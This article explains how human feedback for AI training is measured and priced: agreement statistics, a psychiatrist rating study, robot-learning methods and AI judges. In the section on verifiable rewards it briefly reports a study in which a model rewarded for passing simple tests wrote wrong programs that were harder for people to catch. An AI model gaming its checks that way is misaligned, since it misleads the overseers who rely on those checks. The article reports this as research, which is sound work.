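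## The quality and cost of human input, and what can replace it

An employer can plant known errors only where somebody knows the right answer. For many of the judgements that train AI systems, the closest thing to a right answer is one that several qualified people agree on, so developers need to measure how much those people agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items to which two people give the same label, but this can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each label 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Both call 85 replies safe, both call 5 unsafe, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. But each of them calls 90 replies safe, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, one of the most common measures according to James (2026),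 in *Counting on Consensus*, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure makes sense because the two people agreed on only 5 of the 15 replies that either of them called unsafe. If each had called half the replies unsafe and they had still disagreed on 10, kappa would be 0.80. James therefore recommends considering how common each label is and giving a confidence interval.

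For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. This can happen just because one rater is stricter than another. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they never match, but two ratings drawn at random from the full set differ only about half the time. Alpha is then about −1 if any mismatch counts as a disagreement.

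### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how closely experts agreed when scoring AI replies about mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users who showed signs of conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, potential harm and "boundaries" (how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI). The psychiatrists used the same scoring rubric, practised together for 90 minutes and did not know which model wrote each reply.

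The raters agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and under a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD, but the difference in disagreement was small, at about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

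In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good reply. Expert A first asked whether the reply could hurt someone, and accepted its boundaries if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert B cared most about whether the person would then seek help. Expert C emphasised users' cultural context and gave a high boundaries score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

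A stated rule explains the boundary scores well, but the explanation is less convincing for harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but elsewhere it treats a high harm score as a sign of more harm, and uses this second reading to argue that Expert C was strict throughout. If 5 was the best score, Expert C saw less harm than the others. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that expert disagreement can be this large. The study can't show how common such disagreement is, because it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

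### Careless answers and different standards

Averaging more ratings helps if the raters are careless. If three people each get 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, their majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. Averaging doesn't help when raters apply different standards, because it can produce a score that none of them gave, as when Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 average to 3.

One way to tell noise from a genuine opinion is to ask the same person again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. It proposes repeating items in a later session, rewording them and changing their order. A rater who scores a routine greeting very differently each time is probably supplying noise, but one who repeats the same unusual answer probably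 means it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdict can depend on which raters a developer keeps, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

Repeating ratings won't catch every problem, because two raters can each be consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters' standards can drift over time and recommends periodic audits. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so unless the interviews explain a disagreement, the study can't show whether it reflects a lasting difference in standards or a score that the same person might change a week later.

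Readers of research on human feedback often can't check the quality of that feedback. Jafari and colleagues, citing a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues, report that most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback give no figures in their methods for how often raters agreed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that technical reports also often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers chose raters, wrote instructions and combined answers.

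Jafari and colleagues want developers to publish how much experts agree on each factor and to ask experts to state their approach before they start rating. Developers could then keep the ratings separate by approach, and a crisis hotline could give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose priorities match its purpose. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its developers can't know in advance whether a user is curious or in danger.

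### What human input costs

Disagreement makes expert data more expensive. If one rater's intraclass correlation is ρ, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In the psychiatrists' study, ρ was 0.269 across all eight factors, so reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would require averaging the scores of nine psychiatrists. The boundaries factor would require 32, and their average would be precise but would combine incompatible standards. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores, eight per reply. If scoring a reply took three minutes, that would be 18 hours of work for one psychiatrist and 576 hours for 32.

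Developers may not need many expert examples. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a language model to a specialist field. But with so few, each expert's opinions have more influence on the model.

In robotics, the main demand on people is the time they spend steering robots. Bıyık says in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations. These can be quick to record if the task is short. Cowling's 200 demonstrations with the felt ball came to less than an hour of recorded movement, though setting up the scene each time added to that. Training a general model takes far longer. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and one person working full-time would need about ten years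 to record 20,000 hours.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports paying volunteers $25 for a one-hour session of correcting a simulated robot, which gives a rough guide to price. At that rate, 20,000 hours would cost $500,000 in pay, excluding robots, supervision and failed recordings. Skilled operators may well charge more, and psychiatrists would certainly charge more.

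### Cheaper feedback from non-experts

People who can't steer a robot arm can still say which of two movements they prefer, rank several or rate one as bad, good or very good. Bıyık and colleagues have used comparisons and ratings to fit the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton to its wearer. But each answer contains little information compared with a demonstration, which records the right action at every moment. A choice between two movements gives at most one bit, and a ranking of four gives at most 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders.

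A robot can partly make up for how little it learns from each comparison by choosing its questions well. If it is already 95% sure which of two movements the person will prefer, the answer gives at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit when either choice is equally likely. Bıyık reports that picking the most informative question cut the number of answers needed about tenfold compared with earlier methods. Comments in ordinary language were almost twice as fast as comparisons, because the user watched only one movement and could choose what to criticise.

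Users can also explain a demonstration in words. If someone steers a robot carrying a cup of coffee around a laptop, the recording doesn't show whether they were avoiding the laptop, the edge of the table or a bowl. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, lets the user type a complaint about spilling coffee on the laptop. A language model then adds distance from the laptop to the factors that guide the robot's behavior, extends that factor to other electronics and removes the bowl. Demonstrations still determine how much each factor matters.

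Twelve people tried FLEX, five of them with little or no experience of robots. They rated it above a system that could only add items, both for doing the task and for understanding what they meant. But they were correcting a simulated arm towards a goal set by the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well FLEX would learn someone's own wishes. They also typed their corrections, which avoided the recognition errors that speech could add. The researchers expect FLEX to struggle with unusual preferences, because its language model fills gaps with common sense.

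### Replacing the human judge

One way for developers of language models to avoid collecting a new human judgement for every answer is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices become preference data for training a reward model. The method still depends on people, who write the principles and the text from which the model learned to interpret them. Anthropic has used it to train Claude, a released product, but we can't tell from Claude's everyday use how much difference the method makes.

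An AI judge can be far more consistent than three psychiatrists and still be wrong. Given the principle "set appropriate boundaries", it would have to apply Expert A's standard, Expert C's or one of its own. If it chose the same standard every time, it would agree with itself perfectly (a kappa of 1), and the data would no longer show the experts' disagreement, even though no one had resolved it.

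A second option is to reward the model when a program verifies its output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. People still write the problems, answers and tests, and the model learns whatever those reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, it produced wrong programs that were harder for people to catch. Cursor's Composer was also trained in simulated settings, but its published gains in real use come from users' reactions, so they are not evidence for automatic checks.

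Scoring rubrics suit answers that no program can check. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 2 for asking when the pain started and −4 for an invented diagnosis. A language model then uses the rubric to grade thousands of answers, so the doctor only has to write one rubric per question instead of grading every answer.

The rubric in the psychiatrists' study described the scores for boundaries in detail, but the experts still chose 2 and 4 for the same replies. A narrower item, such as "the reply states that it comes from an AI and not a professional", would probably get almost everyone to agree on whether a reply met it. Experts A and C would then disagree about how many points the item was worth, but that choice would at least be visible, and a developer could test how much it changes the trained model. A higher rubric score is a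 laboratory result, and someone would still need to show that patients fare better.

### Robots with one demonstration

HIL-SERL, which reached 100% success in laboratory tasks, needs an operator ready to take over during practice. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, a system that replaces the takeovers with fixed rules. AutoSERL needs one demonstration with two points marked on its path, one that the robot can safely retreat to and one where it is in stable contact with the object.

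As the robot practises, a window slides along the recorded path. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the program steers the arm towards it. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to the safe point and replays the recorded movement up to contact. When the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening so the robot can find a better path than the recorded one.

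| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

*Training time needed to succeed in 50 of 50 attempts. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations.*

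Trained for the same time as AutoSERL, a version of the method with 20 demonstrations and no interventions of any kind failed every attempt on four of the six tasks and succeeded in at most 20 of 50 attempts on the other two. The timing of help therefore mattered more than the number of demonstrations. But these were laboratory tasks with one held object, one target and the same starting arrangement each time, although the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in a separate test on one task. A person also had to mark successful attempts during training, so the one demonstration was not the only human input.

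### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people are much more plentiful than robot demonstrations, but they don't show which commands to send to a robot's motors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, used about a million video samples to train three models: a policy, a model that predicts what an action will do to the scene, and one that estimates how close the scene is to success. When the robot fails, their method works out a correction from the recording:

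1. It finds a similar moment in a successful attempt.
2. The policy proposes several actions that suit the failed scene but lean towards the successful one.
3. The other two models predict and score the result of each action.
4. The action with the best score becomes a training example.

The average success rate over seven tasks on two real robots rose from 40% to 81%. To test the corrections directly, the researchers put one robot back into 30 failed situations. It recovered in 19 when it used the top-ranked correction and in only one when it used the lowest-ranked. On five of the tasks, the full method succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 52% for a version that wasn't trained on videos.

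The method still used 25 remote-controlled demonstrations per task, and people reset the scene and labelled each attempt. None of the rival methods received expert corrections, so the study doesn't show whether generated corrections are as good as an operator's. About 7% of the method's corrections were for failures that were already beyond repair, such as when the scene had changed irreversibly. All the tests were staged, so they are not evidence of reliability in a home or workplace.

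### Handing the set-up to an AI agent

AI agents are beginning to take over the routine work that these methods leave to people. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which a coding agent sets up safety limits, automatic resets and a check for success, with some human feedback. The agent then tests and improves strategies on real robots. A fleet of eight robots reached up to 99% success on difficult tasks.

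Simulation can also replace much of the physical practice. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes rebuilding a real task as a simulation and varying its objects, clutter and physics thousands of times. The company reports early results in which robots learned complex tasks this way with no real-world training data, then worked reliably for hours on physical hardware.

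*Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having an AI agent build the simulation, generate the data, train the policy and repeat the process until the policy works on a real robot. The agent does its slow reasoning during development, so the finished policy can react quickly. The method uses no human demonstrations of the task, but someone still has to specify the task, and the agent needs some basis for judging results. The paper's abstract lists precise, forceful and multi-arm tasks but gives no success rates. Even a high rate would not show how well such a robot works in customers' homes, which an agent may simulate wrongly.

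### Who decides what counts as success?

The main reasons for removing people from training are practical. Liu and colleagues, who built AutoSERL, point out that operators get tired, react at varying speeds and cost money for every hour of practice. Chen and colleagues add that expert oversight becomes harder to maintain as robots take on more tasks in more places. The experiments show that robots can do without much of the human help.

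The opposing argument is that nobody can automate a judgement before deciding what it should be. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly want developers to find out whether ratings express real preferences before building better ways to learn from them.

The robot experiments mostly remove the need for people to show the right movement. They are much weaker evidence that people can stop defining success, since people still marked the outcomes in two of the studies. Defining success takes little work when the task is to put a plug in a socket. HIL-SERL's operator needed about five minutes to record the examples used to train a program to detect success, and ENPIRE's agent builds such a check with only some human feedback. But a check for a plugged-in cable won't detect a scratched case unless someone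 includes that in the check. The wearer has to judge whether an exoskeleton is comfortable. For a reply to a suicidal user, most of the work is deciding what counts as good, and replacing the psychiatrists with an AI judge would only make it harder to see who had decided.

### When the model is better than its judge

People may know what they want but be unable to tell whether a result achieves it. This matters little when the result is easy to measure. AutoSERL's trained robot, for example, inserted a plug in 54 steps after learning from a demonstration that took 99, an improvement anyone can check by counting. It matters more in medicine, where GPT-4 alone scored higher on written cases than doctors using conventional resources.

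Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions and is right 85% of the time. The judge will approve 85% of the answers from a model that is always right, but every answer from a model that copies all the judge's mistakes and so is right only 85% of the time. Training on this judge's marks therefore favours the less accurate model. A majority vote among several judges removes only the mistakes they don't share, though that can be enough to make a model more accurate than any one of them. James cites researchers who warn against treating human agreement as a hard ceiling on a model's performance.

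Developers then need evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's impression. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a mathematical proof too long for any reviewer to follow, though a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In the Swedish mammography trial, two years of follow-up revealed cancers that the radiologists and the AI had both missed.

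Mental-health advice would need similar follow-up. Expert A warned that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years, which people can't detect by rating a single reply. A trial could assign users to different versions of a chatbot and record how many seek care and how their symptoms change over the following months. Researchers would have to choose those measures beforehand with both patients and psychiatrists, because a version that sends more people to a doctor may also drive away some who have nobody else to talk to.
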